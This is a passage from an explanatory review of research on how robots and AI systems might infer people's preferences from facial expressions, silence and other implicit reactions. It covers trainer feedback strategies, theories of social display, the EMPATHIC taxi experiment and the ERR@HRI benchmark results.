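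There is little evidence on whether one form of feedback replaces another. Li and colleagues told some museum visitors to use their faces as well as the keys, and these visitors pressed the keys about as often as the others. Facial feedback did not replace button presses there, but having a button could still lead people to show less on their faces. The REPAIR-Corpus shows that people can notice a mistake without showing it, but not how often they do so when they have no button. Researchers could test the button's effect by removing it from half of the conversations, then asking people to watch their own recordings and say which utterances they had considered mistakes.

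The raters and the model also had no sound, so they would miss a complaint like "that's not what I asked" if the user said it with a blank face.

### Silence as approval and as criticism

To interpret a person's silence, a system needs information about what her silence usually means. Most people who trained the animated dog used one of two strategies, which Loftin and colleagues call *reward-focused* and *balanced*. Reward-focused trainers praised correct moves and ignored wrong ones, so their silence implied criticism. Balanced trainers responded to both. A few trainers were *punishment-focused* and responded mainly to mistakes, so their silence implied approval.

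How common each type is depends on who the trainers are. The 227 training sessions with the dog came from 105 people, and 55 per cent of the sessions were reward-focused. Loftin and colleagues had recruited some of these people from online communities for dog trainers, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is a common method. They later paid online workers to train a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. Of those sessions, 11 per cent were reward-focused and about 86 per cent were balanced. The agent's appearance made no significant difference.

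A model that learned from dog trainers what silence means would therefore treat many other people's silence as criticism. The dog experiment's formula for silence can illustrate this with three hypothetical owners. Each dislikes one in five of the changes their robot makes and misjudges what the robot has done one time in ten. The first responds to 90 per cent of what she thinks is right and 10 per cent of what she thinks is wrong. The second reverses those rates, and the third responds to 90 per cent of both.

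| Owner | Probability of silence if she dislikes the change | Probability of silence if she likes it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of dislike after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 | 53% |
| Mostly complains | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 5% |
| Does both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 20% |

The first figure comes from 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. She recognises a change she dislikes 90% of the time, and then says nothing in 90% of those cases. The other 10% of the time she mistakes it for a good one, and forgets to praise it in 10% of those cases.

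Suppose the robot knows that its owner either mostly praises or mostly complains, with an even chance of each. Silence then has a probability of 0.5 whether or not she likes the change, so the estimated probability that she dislikes it stays at 20 per cent. If she then says "thank you" once for something else, the odds that she mostly praises become 9 to 1. The next time she is silent, the probability that she dislikes what the robot did rises from 20 to 44 per cent.

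Trainers can also change their habits partway through a session. In the first of the two volunteer experiments, trainers kept to one strategy in 85 per cent of sessions. In another 7 per cent, they began by mostly rewarding and ended by punishing mistakes as well. Loftin and colleagues suggest that once the agent was nearly always right, its mistakes stood out. If such a trainer also stops praising, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' "diminishing returns", her silence goes from meaning criticism to meaning approval within one session. Loftin and colleagues' model does not allow for such changes, though they say it could be extended.

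If an agent averages its scores and counts silence as a neutral zero, its estimate of an action will fall once the trainer stops praising it. Fading praise causes the same problem for TAMER. In Loftin and colleagues' first experiment, an algorithm of this kind learned the whole task in 19 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 per cent for one that ignored silence. The problem does not seem to have done much harm in these short sessions, but it could matter more for a household robot, which might go months without further feedback on a route its owner likes.

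All of these trainers taught an agent by pressing keys. People choose when to press a key, so it makes sense to talk about their strategy. They have much less control over a frown, and an owner who never says thank you may still smile. A system would need to learn separately what her silence means and what her lack of expression means.

### Correcting for drift

A robot can test whether its owner still reacts to things she dislikes by making a small deliberate mistake, such as putting the laundry basket down next to the dishwasher. If she frowns or complains, she isn't too tired to react and hasn't given up, so her calm about the kitchen route probably comes from contentment or habituation. If she barely reacts, the robot can try again on a morning after she has slept well. She should react more strongly then if she was only tired, but probably won't if she has given up.

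Her reaction to the mistake doesn't show whether she is content with the route or has just got used to it, because in both cases she would react to the basket and ignore the route. To find out, the robot would have to go back to the hallway for a while and see whether she seems relieved.

The same planted mistake can also serve as a yardstick for other reactions. Suppose software scores the strength of the owner's displeasure from 0 to 5. In the robot's first week, the misplaced basket draws a reaction of 2.0. Three months later the same mistake draws only 1.2, or 60 per cent as much. The robot then tries a new way of folding towels, and she reacts with 1.1. To estimate how strongly she would have reacted in the first week, it divides by 0.6:

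1.1 × (2.0 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 1.8

The correction shows that the folding annoys her nearly as much as the misplaced basket, whereas a robot that compared 1.1 with the original 2.0 would conclude that it bothers her about half as much.

This calculation assumes that she minds the misplaced basket as much as she ever did. If she has come to find it funny, her weaker reaction reflects a real change of opinion and the robot should not correct for it. The calculation also assumes that her other reactions have shrunk in the same proportion, which is plausible if she is tired or has become less expressive around the robot in general. If she has only got used to misplaced baskets, her reaction to the towels has not shrunk and the right figure is still 1.1. The robot could reduce this problem by using a different mistake each time, but it would need to know that she minded them all equally to begin with.

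Reactions might also fall by a fixed amount rather than a fixed proportion. Adding back the lost 0.8 gives 1.9 for the towels, almost the same as the proportional correction. For a faint late reaction of 0.3, however, the proportional correction gives 0.5 and the fixed one gives 1.1. Planting both a minor and a more serious mistake would help show which method fits her better.

The corrected score is also sensitive to measurement error. If the late reaction to the basket was really 0.9 or 1.5 instead of 1.2, the towels' corrected score would be 2.4 or 1.5. Averaging reactions to several planted mistakes would narrow this range, but each mistake gives the owner another reason to be annoyed. In "I'm done" people reacted more strongly as failures accumulated, so the owner's reaction to a mistake planted just after several real ones would reflect her frustration as much as her expressiveness.

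Dividing by 0.6 leaves a reaction of zero unchanged, so for silence the robot has to correct the probabilities instead. Suppose the owner visibly reacted to 8 of 10 planted mistakes in the first month but only 3 of 10 in the third, and that in both months she looked displeased at 5 per cent of the changes she liked. If she dislikes one in five changes, silence lowers the probability of dislike from 20 to 5 per cent in the first month, but only to 16 per cent in the third. Ten mistakes a month give only a rough estimate of these rates, but a robot that ignored the change would be most confident of her approval when she had stopped showing what she thought.

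Janssens and colleagues recommend that robots ask for feedback where they need it. Asking is particularly useful once planted mistakes stop drawing any reaction. An owner who has given up may not answer at first, and the robot will have to change something she complained about to give her a reason to answer.

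## Separating social display from private feeling

The robot rolls through the kitchen, and its owner smiles as her guests admire it. She may like the route, or she may be smiling for the guests. A *social display* is an expression shaped by its audience or purpose, whatever the person feels. Some psychologists think social display occasionally distorts the signs of feeling, while others think it is the main reason people make facial expressions.

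### Two theories of what expressions are for

Ekman's theory gives each basic emotion its own facial programme. He explains social display by *display rules*, learned norms that lead people to hide, exaggerate or replace an expression, as when someone smiles over a disappointing present. His best-known evidence came from an experiment with Japanese and American participants. By his account, both groups showed the same expressions in private and differed only when other people were present.

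The psychologist Alan Fridlund once published with Ekman but came to reject this account. Fridlund (2015), in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, compares human facial expressions to animal signals, which biologists now regard as ways to influence what others do next. On this *behavioural ecology view*, as Crivelli and Fridlund (2018) describe it in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, a smile invites someone to play or be friendly, a pout asks for help or protection, and a scowl presses someone to give way. None of these expressions requires a particular feeling. Fridlund cites a study in which people matched faces to descriptions such as "back off or I'll attack" as consistently as to words such as "anger", so such matching experiments can't show which theory is right.

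The two theories lead a robot to different inferences about its owner's scowl. If the scowl expresses anger, the robot still has to work out what made her angry. If she is scowling to make the robot leave, the scowl indicates roughly what she wants, though perhaps only for the next few minutes, since she might send the robot away from a route she normally likes.

| Situation | Ekman's account | Behavioural ecology view |
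|---|---|---|
| Alone | Feelings show freely, though Ekman later allowed that some people follow display rules even then | People make faces at someone they imagine, or at an object they treat as an agent |
| Watched | Display rules may weaken, exaggerate or mask what a person feels | Expressions depend on who is there and what the person wants from them |
| Facing a robot | Feelings show freely unless the person applies display rules to robots | Expressions depend on whether the person treats the robot as something she can influence |

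The entries for robots extend the theories beyond the cases they were built for.

### Smiling at friends, present or imagined

Bowlers face the pins when the ball hits them and turn round to their friends a few seconds later, so their reaction to the result can be observed separately from their reaction to company. Kraut and Johnston (1979), in *Social and emotional messages of smiling*, observed 1,793 balls at a bowling alley. Bowlers often smiled while looking at or talking to others, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second study of 166 balls, they rarely smiled at the pins and often smiled at their friends. All About Psychology's *The Psychology of Smiling* puts the rate of smiling after a strike or spare at 4 per cent before bowlers turned round and 42 per cent afterwards.

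Timing may account for part of that tenfold difference. In the experiments on surprise, smiles took several seconds to appear, and by then a bowler would have turned round. But a delay doesn't explain why smiling depended more on company than on the score. Kraut reports in *Why Bowlers Smile* that the research has since been replicated several times.

Kraut and Johnston also found some evidence that smiles reflect feeling. Hockey fans smiled both when they were socially involved and after events that favoured their team. Pedestrians smiled much more when talking, but only slightly more in nice weather than in unpleasant weather.

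People also smile when alone, which seems to count against a purely social explanation. Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, tested whether imagined company could be the reason. He showed 64 students a 13-minute video of babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch. Sixteen students came and watched alone. The rest brought a friend, who sat beside them, supposedly watched the same video in another room, or supposedly took a psychological test down the hall. Electrodes on the students' cheeks recorded the smiling muscle, but Fridlund told the students that the electrodes detected brain waves.

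The table converts his logarithmic averages back into microvolts and shows happiness on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Where the friend was | Left cheek | Right cheek | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friend came | 15 | 20 | 58 |
| Supposedly taking a test | 18 | 20 | 61 |
| Supposedly watching elsewhere | 27 | 26 | 54 |
| Sitting beside the student | 27 | 27 | 65 |

Students who believed that a friend was watching elsewhere smiled about as much as those with a friend beside them, and clearly more than those who came alone. The results for the fourth group, whose friend was taking a test, were inconclusive. Yet the four groups did not differ significantly in happiness.

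Fridlund concluded that social context predicts smiles better than emotion does. His test statistics imply that smiling shared about 16 per cent of its variation with viewing condition and 5 per cent with happiness, and the second figure could be due to chance. But this is weak evidence that feeling plays no part. A study of 64 people could easily miss a link as modest as the average link found in the later meta-analyses. Each student also gave just one happiness rating for the whole video, so the experiment couldn't show whether people smiled more during the parts they enjoyed more.

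Smiling also depends on what people are watching. Fridlund describes an earlier study in which people watched a monkey playing, a dog playing and an ocean scene on their own. They reported equal happiness at all three, but they smiled at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. An owner might smile more at a puppy-shaped robot than at a dishwasher they value just as much.

Most people don't expect smiles to diverge from happiness in this way. When Fridlund described his experiment to 24 undergraduates and 5 graduate students who studied faces and emotion, both groups predicted that happier viewers would smile more. People who label recordings for a reaction model may assume the same.

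Telling observers about the situation might help them separate display from feeling. In *Are Facial Displays Social?* (Fernández-Dols, Carrera and Russell, 2002), 20 Canadian students saw an emotional face and a neutral face of the same person. They decided which face went with thinking something, such as "We have won the prize!", and which went with telling it to someone. They matched the emotional face with telling in 81 per cent of trials, and Spanish and Canadian students in a second experiment did so in 72 per cent. These results concern what observers find plausible rather than how people's faces move, but they suggest that observers take social purpose into account when the task draws attention to it.

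### Evidence that feeling still matters

Ekman's side replied that not all smiles are alike. In *The Duchenne smile* (1990), Ekman, Davidson and Friesen recorded people watching pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Unlike other smiles, Duchenne smiles, which also tighten the muscle around the eye, were more common during the pleasant films and were related to reports of positive emotion. Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993) found that enjoyment smiles were smoother and more consistent in length than other smiles, whether women were watching films alone or were with someone.

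Fridlund answers that his students were physically alone when they smiled more for an absent friend, and Ekman's theory at the time would have counted smiles made alone as genuine. He also cites later studies in which company affected Duchenne smiles at least as much as other smiles, and studies in which people produced Duchenne smiles on purpose. In *Expression Authenticity*, Zloteanu and Krumhuber (2021) likewise see no strong evidence that some facial muscles move only when a feeling is real. People can produce convincing expressions of emotions they don't feel, and observers are poor at spotting the fake expressions.

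In *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State* (1994), Hess, Banse and Kappas varied how strongly the material was meant to move participants, how social the setting was and how well the audience knew them. They concluded that feeling and social situation both affect how intense an expression is.

Parkinson (2005), in *Do facial movements express emotions or communicate motives?*, finds that the presence of other people can increase or reduce facial expression, depending on the emotion and the relationship. Both theories can explain why people hold back in front of others, but Ekman's has more trouble explaining some of the cases in which they show more. The evidence on surprise is disputed. Crivelli and Fridlund report that when people stepped out of a laboratory into an unexpected room, those with a friend looked more surprised than those alone or with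 a stranger, though they didn't report feeling more surprised. Reisenzein and colleagues found no such effect in their review.

Both theories are hard to refute. Ekman eventually accepted that people may follow display rules when alone, but, as Fridlund complains, he gave no way to tell when they do. Crivelli and Fridlund hold that people are never psychologically alone, which lets them explain any solitary smile as a message to someone imagined. Blushing is harder for their view to explain because, as Zloteanu and Krumhuber point out, it can reveal an emotion the person would rather hide.

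A reaction model can leave this argument unsettled, but it needs to account for who is present. Suppose that when the owner is alone, she smiles at 30 per cent of the changes she likes and 10 per cent of those she dislikes. With guests, she smiles at 70 and 60 per cent. She is therefore three times as likely to smile at a change she likes as at one she dislikes when she is alone, but only about 1.2 times as likely when she has guests. Subtracting the extra smiles wouldn't restore the lost information, because the gap in smiling rates between liked and disliked changes has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 10.

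### Whether machines count as an audience

Crivelli and Fridlund note that people make faces at computers that crash and at drinks machines that keep their change, but regard it as an open question whether people display to machines as they do to each other. They expect faces made at objects to be briefer and less varied because objects don't respond, though they allow that computers demanding constant visual attention may be an exception.

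Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had participants work with a computer and then rate its performance. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who answered on another computer or on paper. They seemed to soften their criticism, as people do when the person asking for their opinion is the one who did the work.

This politeness may not have lasted. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original experiment behind the theory that "computers are social actors" and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers like people. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for technology that is still new, in which case it could still apply to some robots and chatbots.

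Kroczek, Frank and colleagues (2025), in *Communicative Social Intentions Modulate Emotional Mimicry Responses*, had 68 people send happy, neutral or angry emojis to virtual agents, which then smiled or frowned. Participants were told that the agent would react to their emoji, but smiles and frowns followed each kind of emoji equally often. A smile felt more pleasant after a happy emoji than after an angry one, and it activated the participant's own smiling muscle more. A frown felt worse after a happy emoji and made participants frown more. Even sending an emoji with a single key press activated the matching facial muscles.

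A user may frown more at a machine that seems to rebuff her, even if it otherwise behaves the same. But Kroczek and colleagues' experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show whether the agents influenced participants' expressions as much as a person would have.

People may show their reactions less to a robot than to another person. Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies*, examined 201 videos of robots breaking social norms or failing technically. People smiled, nodded and shook their heads less when they were alone with the robot than when an experimenter or another person was present. A model trained on laboratory recordings may therefore learn from signals meant partly for the researcher, and these signals may be much rarer in a home.

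People often smiled when the robots made errors. *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* (2023) also describes a study in which participants liked a deliberately faulty robot better than one that made no mistakes. A smile at an error may therefore show sincere affection for the robot without meaning that the person wants it to repeat the error.

### Expressive people, reserved people and different cultures

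People differ greatly in how visibly they react to the same robot. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), 11 people taught a small humanoid robot the "Hokey Pokey", a children's dance. The robot copied their movements but made a deliberate mistake, either adding steps or cutting the sequence short. After each attempt it asked whether it had danced correctly, and the person answered "affirmative" or "negative". Coders counted the person's nonverbal reactions up to that answer.

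People showed about 32 reactions each on average. Three showed only around a dozen, even though they noticed mistakes, while the most expressive person showed more than 77. Frowns averaged 0.21 per correct demonstration of a limb's movements and 0.53 per incorrect one. Smiles and nods were also about twice as frequent, on average, when the robot made a mistake, although Hayes and colleagues associate both with correct dancing. This may be partly because some mistakes lengthened the demonstration, leaving more time for reactions of every kind.

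One participant frowned for several seconds, sighed, closed their eyes, glanced away and frowned again, then answered "affirmative". The frowns may have had nothing to do with the dance, or the participant may have wanted to get on with the session. Hayes and colleagues had seen people in early trials ignore mistakes for that reason. Four participants partly blamed themselves for the robot's failures, which could also make a person reluctant to mark it down. A reaction model trained on these answers would learn that this sequence meant approval, though the frowns may have reflected the participant's opinion more accurately than the answer did.

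If reserve lowers a person's frown rates in the same proportion for changes they like and dislike, a frown is still equally strong evidence of dislike, but the absence of one is weaker evidence of approval. Suppose an expressive owner has the frown rates used earlier, 40 per cent for changes she dislikes and 10 per cent for those she likes, while a reserved owner frowns at 12 and 3 per cent. Each dislikes one change in five. The likelihood ratio of a frown is 4 for both, but not frowning lowers the probability of dislike from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent for the expressive owner and only to about 18.5 per cent for the reserved one.

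Comparing the two owners' overall frown rates would be a worse mistake. The expressive owner frowns at 16 per cent of all changes and the reserved one at 4.8 per cent, though they dislike the same number. If a company fitted its model to expressive users and then applied the earlier formula to the reserved owner, it would estimate that he or she dislikes (0.048 − 0.1) ÷ (0.4 − 0.1), or about −17 per cent, of changes. That figure is obviously wrong, but with a less reserved owner the formula could give a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

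Culture can change what an expression means as well as how often people make it. In Ekman's theory, a gasping face with wide eyes and an open mouth expresses fear everywhere. Crivelli and Fridlund report that the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea understand it as a threat. Islanders matched the face to threat in several kinds of test, and carvings more than a century old show flying witches using it to threaten villagers. Observers have also recorded it as a threat display in several small societies in Africa, the Amazon and the Pacific. A robot trained only on Western interpretations might approach to reassure someone who was warning it off.

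Rescaling can't correct this kind of error, because the model's interpretation of the facial expression is wrong. Correcting it would require examples from the people who will use the model, labeled by someone who understands what the expression means locally.

### Reactions meant to steer the system

People who know that a system adapts to their reactions have a reason to change those reactions, as the museum visitors did when they exaggerated their expressions. Exaggeration can help as long as the user wants the system to understand her. If the owner goes from frowning at 40 per cent of the changes she dislikes to frowning at 80 per cent, and still frowns at only 10 per cent of those she likes, the likelihood ratio of her frown rises from 4 to 8.

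Exaggeration does more harm when a system has to judge how strongly people feel. Suppose the robot adds up everyone's reactions, each on a scale from −5 to +5. The owner values the kitchen route at −1 and her husband values it at +3, so honest reactions total +2 and the robot uses the kitchen. If she scowls as hard as she can, the total falls to −2 and the robot takes the hallway. Her husband can then beam at +5, which brings the total to zero, and the robot can no longer tell that the route matters more to him.

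People may also fake a reaction for some unrelated purpose. An owner expecting guests might frown at her cleaning robot to get it out of the room, even though she likes how it cleans. Someone might also praise a chatbot insincerely to get better work out of it. Other users might keep their faces blank because they don't want a company to learn from their reactions.

The behavioural ecology view treats such reactions as signals of what a person will do, not as corrupted readings of an inner state. Fridlund gives the example of a used-car salesman with a winning smile. The salesman's happiness matters little to a customer, who has good reason to care whether the smile predicts fair treatment. Fridlund thinks people judge a signal by a moving average of how reliable that person's signals have been in that context.

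A robot could keep a similar record. After some of the owner's frowns, it could let her choose the next route and check whether she avoids the one she frowned at. If r is its current estimate of how often her frowns agree with her choices, it could update the estimate by

r ← r + 0.1 × (outcome − r),

where the outcome is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. An estimate of 0.80 would fall to 0.72 after one disagreement. She could still choose dishonestly to protect her reputation, but she would then have to live with the route she chose. The record should also include how often she avoids the same route without frowning, since a high score is uninformative if she always picks the hallway.

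Users may also test whether the robot responds to their tone. One participant in Hayes and colleagues' study changed the inflection of "affirmative", noticed that the robot didn't react, and gave this as a reason to doubt that it had thoughts. Users who learn that their tone has no effect may stop using it to communicate.

### Baselines, private ratings and hidden observation

Using a separate baseline for each person helps account for stable differences in expressiveness. Crivelli and Fridlund describe a project that built a face model for each participant. Participants taught a robot the names of objects, and the researchers labelled each recording by whether the robot then succeeded or failed. The system recognised success and failure as accurately as people did on average. But people can be poor judges, as the raters of Furhat's conversations were. A robot can also name an object correctly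 in a way the user dislikes.

A baseline recorded when the owner is alone will also fail when she has guests. The robot could keep a separate baseline for each kind of company, but splitting 40 test events across four kinds would leave only ten for each.

Comparing sessions with and without an audience measures the audience's effect directly, provided the sessions are assigned at random. If the owner smiles at the kitchen route in company but not alone, many of those smiles were probably for the guests. However, a session with a camera is never entirely unobserved. Fridlund's students smiled for a friend they believed to be in another room, and an owner might smile for an engineer she imagines watching the recording. She may also treat the robot as an audience.

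Private ratings can reveal opinions that she hides from her guests. If she is polite to machines, she should record her ratings on paper or on a separate device rather than give them to the robot, though she may still wonder who will read them. An end-of-day rating also has Fridlund's problem of covering many events with one number, but asking her after every event would interrupt her constantly.

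The remaining option is to avoid telling people who is watching or what they are watching for. In Fridlund's experiment, nobody guessed that he was studying the effect of company, and only 5 of the 64 students mentioned smiling, laughing or movements in their guesses. Hayes and colleagues also hid their purpose, and none of their participants identified it. Participants in both experiments consented to take part and learned the truth afterwards. A household robot that records covertly for months would have neither safeguard and would also record guests who had never agreed to anything.

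The owner could instead agree in advance to recordings at random times, with the right to watch and delete them later, and guests could give their consent before they come in. This respects her consent but loses some of the benefit, because she knows the robot may be recording at any moment. Deletion also biases the sample if she mostly removes the scowls she regrets.

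## Training and testing a model that reads reactions

To train a reaction model, researchers need recordings of people whose preferences they already know. The owner of the laundry robot has never said how much each route is worth to her, so recordings of her frowns have no labels. In their 2020 experiment, Cui and colleagues had participants watch a simulated taxi and based their pay on its earnings, so the researchers knew in advance which events each person should welcome. They called the method EMPATHIC.

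### The taxi experiment

Seventeen people took part, mostly computer science students. Each started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. The taxi drove itself around a grid of 64 squares. It earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers added or took away chips after each session, and participants exchanged their chips for a gift card at the end.

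The taxi drove badly by design. After each pickup or collision, a program randomly chose whether the taxi would head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars next, and it sometimes changed the target on the way. Participants sat in an isolated room and knew that a camera was recording their reactions, but nobody had asked them to teach the taxi.

Before trusting a model with these recordings, the six authors tried to interpret them themselves. Each watched one episode from every participant, with coloured squares hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three kinds of object from most to least valuable. They scored each ranking with a rank correlation, Kendall's τ:

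τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Three objects make three pairs, so a ranking with one pair in the wrong order scores (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about .33. Random rankings average 0. The authors averaged .21, or about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, which was not significantly better than chance. The best author scored .57, or 78 per cent of pairs, and one scored below zero. The best score remained significant after a correction for testing six people, so the faces contained usable information, but most of the authors could not get much of it from them.

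The model worked in four steps.

1. Software called OpenFace measured the action units and head position in each frame of video.
2. A program calculated how quickly the head was moving back and forth, which helps to detect nods and shakes, and merged neighbouring frames.
3. A neural network took the merged frames from the moment of an event onwards and estimated the probability that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5.
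4. A final calculation combined these probabilities across an episode to find the most likely ranking of the three objects.

If the taxi hits a parked car, the network might assign a probability of 50 per cent to −5, 30 per cent to −1 and 20 per cent to +6. The calculation would then multiply the probability of every ranking that puts parked cars last by 0.5, second by 0.3 and first by 0.2. It does the same for every other event and selects the ranking with the highest result. The researchers gave the network no information about the map or the taxi's actions so that they could try it on a different task.

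They tested the model in three ways. First, they kept an episode from each participant out of training and tested the model on those episodes. It ranked the objects significantly better than chance (p = .0024), but it had already been trained on other episodes with the same people.

The second test used ten new people, each of whom watched only one episode. As they watched, the taxi updated its estimate of the rewards and changed its driving to match. It earned more than a taxi following a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven its final estimate of the most likely rewards led to the best driving. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, Cui and colleagues ran these sessions at home with friends, who were unpaid and had not practiced driving the taxi. The researchers suspect that these conditions made the results worse, but friends may also have been more expressive than strangers.

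In the third test, 14 of the original participants watched a robot arm sort rubbish. They earned $2 when the robot put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. The researchers used the taxi model to score how positive people's reactions were, averaged the scores across people and ranked the robot's eight possible movements. This ranking had a correlation of .70 with the correct one. The model therefore transferred to a new task, but it wasn't tested on new people. Averaging also cancels out some individual habits and unrelated smiles, but a robot in one household has far fewer people to average over.

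### What payment and isolation controlled

Payment gave everyone in the taxi experiment the same reason to like or dislike each event. The isolated room kept guests and most distractions away. Participants took a practice drive first, so their later frowns were less likely to come from working out the rules. The short sessions left little time for fatigue.

Surprise was harder to remove, because someone who has leased a taxi probably expects it to look for passengers, so a collision is both unwelcome and unexpected. A model could do well in this experiment partly by detecting surprise, and would then misread an owner who is pleasantly surprised to find her laundry already folded. Cui and colleagues also left out changing expectations and distraction, although people outside a laboratory are often busy with their own tasks.

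The reactions were better evidence of whether an event was good or bad than of how bad it was. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, while smiles were common but had no strong link with either. Single gestures looked much alike after the taxi hit a roadblock, which lost $1, and after it hit a parked car, which lost $5. In a separate analysis, the researchers started the ranking calculation from several mistaken assumptions, and the hardest to correct was 90 per cent confidence in a ranking that swapped the two losses. A taxi that treats the two collisions as equally bad will make the wrong trade-off, hitting one parked car to avoid two roadblocks and losing $5 instead of $2.

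### Matching a reaction to its event

In the taxi recordings, frowns and nods most often began about 1.5 seconds after an event, which is slower than a typical button press. But participants could also see a collision coming, and reactions of all kinds tended to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it. A household robot that starts a new action every two seconds would therefore have about three actions that could explain each frown.

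One solution is to assign a probability to each possible cause of a reaction. Suppose the laundry robot bumps a chair, puts down the basket two seconds later, and sees its owner frown one second after that. If delays of one second are three times as common as delays of three seconds, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is frowning at the basket. But people mind bumped chairs more than baskets, and if a bump is twice as likely to make her frown, the odds fall to 3 to 2, or 60 per cent for the basket and 40 per cent for the chair. If half her frowns have nothing to do with the robot, the figures become 30 and 20 per cent. Working out what she was reacting to requires an estimate of what she dislikes, so a model has to learn both together.

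Treating delayed reactions as immediate can be worse for learning than ignoring them altogether. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) showed this for existing learning algorithms in two simple navigation games, using computer programs as observers. The observers' feedback arrived immediately 30 per cent of the time, one step late 60 per cent of the time and two steps late 10 per cent of the time. The paper's own algorithm assumed that all three delays were equally likely, which was wrong but close enough for it to learn well. It also combined the feedback with rewards from the game and gradually reduced the weight of the feedback, so early mistakes did not last. Real faces would be harder to learn from, because the simulated observers had no moods and never reacted to anything outside the game.

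Dividing the blame for a reaction among several events works only if their order varies. If the robot always bumps the chair just before putting down the basket, more recordings will not show which of the two annoys its owner.

Cui and colleagues had a related problem when they trained their network to judge every step the taxi took, including how much better or worse each action was than the taxi's usual behaviour. The network memorised the training data and failed on new data. They suspect *time-aliasing*, where the video around one step looks almost the same as the video around the next, but the two steps can have very different values. Predicting only pickups and collisions worked better, probably because these were further apart in time.

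Some reactions that follow a system's actions are caused by something else, and their share can be estimated by comparison with periods when the system is idle. If a robot's owner starts to frown in 12 per cent of the four-second periods after it acts and in 10 per cent of similar periods when it is idle, about five in six of the frowns that follow its actions would have happened anyway. The comparison is fair only if she is doing the same things in both kinds of period.

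### The ERR@HRI competitions

Since 2024, an annual competition called ERR@HRI has let research teams test their models on the same recordings of people reacting to robot errors. In all three rounds, nobody in the test recordings appeared in the training data, so the results measure how well a model reads people it wasn't trained on.

*ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which used recordings of 23 employees talking to a robotic wellbeing coach at work over four weeks. Two annotators marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting, and when the employee seemed uncomfortable or confused. The organisers' baseline model, which gave teams a score to beat, was 71 per cent accurate at detecting robot mistakes. But mistakes took up only 17 per cent of the test recordings, so a program that always answered "no mistake" would have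 been about 83 per cent accurate.

*Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of errors that the model labels as errors with the share of everything else that it labels as error-free. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent, however rare errors are. The 2024 baseline scored 54 per cent for robot mistakes and 57 per cent for signs of awkwardness.

The second round, described in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* by Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), used almost 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. Annotators marked 414 errors by the system and 224 occasions when a user seemed to interrupt to correct it. The baseline model was 97 per cent accurate at detecting these interruptions, but only about 3 per cent of the three-second stretches contained one, so a model that never detected any would have been about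 as accurate.

The organisers also simulated live use, counting an error as detected if the model's alarm came within a second of it. The baseline detected 29 per cent of the interruptions and raised 97 false alarms. It detected 40 per cent of the system's errors with 163 false alarms, or almost one a minute if the 20 test sessions were of average length. A robot that apologised at every alarm would soon annoy its users. These figures may be too favourable, because the organisers adjusted the model's threshold after seeing its results on the test data.

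*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes two collections of webcam recordings for the third round. In the main one, 45 people watched 40 videos of robots or humans failing and 6 control videos in which nothing went wrong. The test set had 326 clips from nine people, 283 filmed during failure videos and 43 during control videos. A model that always answered "failure" would be right 87 per cent of the time (283 ÷ 326).

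The baseline model had a balanced accuracy of .504. Its other published scores make it possible to work out what it did:

| | Model answered "failure" | Model answered "control" | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 283 failure clips | 259 | 24 | 91.5% |
| 43 control clips | 39 | 4 | 9.3% |

The model classified 91.5 per cent of failure clips and 9.3 per cent of control clips correctly, an average of 50.4 per cent. It was right about 263 clips overall, or 81 per cent, which is worse than always answering "failure". Because it also answered "failure" for 91 per cent of control clips, that answer had a likelihood ratio of about 1.01 and was almost no evidence of a failure.

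The organisers ranked teams mainly by *macro F1*, which scores each of the two kinds of clip on missed cases and false alarms, then averages the two scores. The baseline scored .502 on this measure, while always answering "failure" would score only .46, so .5 is not the chance level for every measure.

These results are also imprecise because there were only 43 control clips. Even if the clips were independent, the margin of error for a model's accuracy on these clips could be about 15 percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the clips came from only nine people and clips of the same person tend to be similar.

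In the second collection, on anticipation, 29 people watched videos that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. The baseline model classified each person's prediction from about two seconds of footage of their face, with a balanced accuracy of .572.

Other teams have beaten the baselines. The winning entry in 2024, *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*, combined several fast classifiers that update their predictions as new video arrives. Two teams beat the baselines in 2025, and three beat at least one of them in 2026. But the organisers' papers on all three rounds give scores only for the baselines, so they do not show how far above chance the winners scored.

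Lopsided test sets can also make accuracy misleading in research on models that watch the robot instead of the user. *FailBench* (2026) discusses a test with 445 failures and 55 successes. One model's published accuracy on it was 90 per cent, but always answering "failure" would have scored 89 per cent.

### Known people and new people

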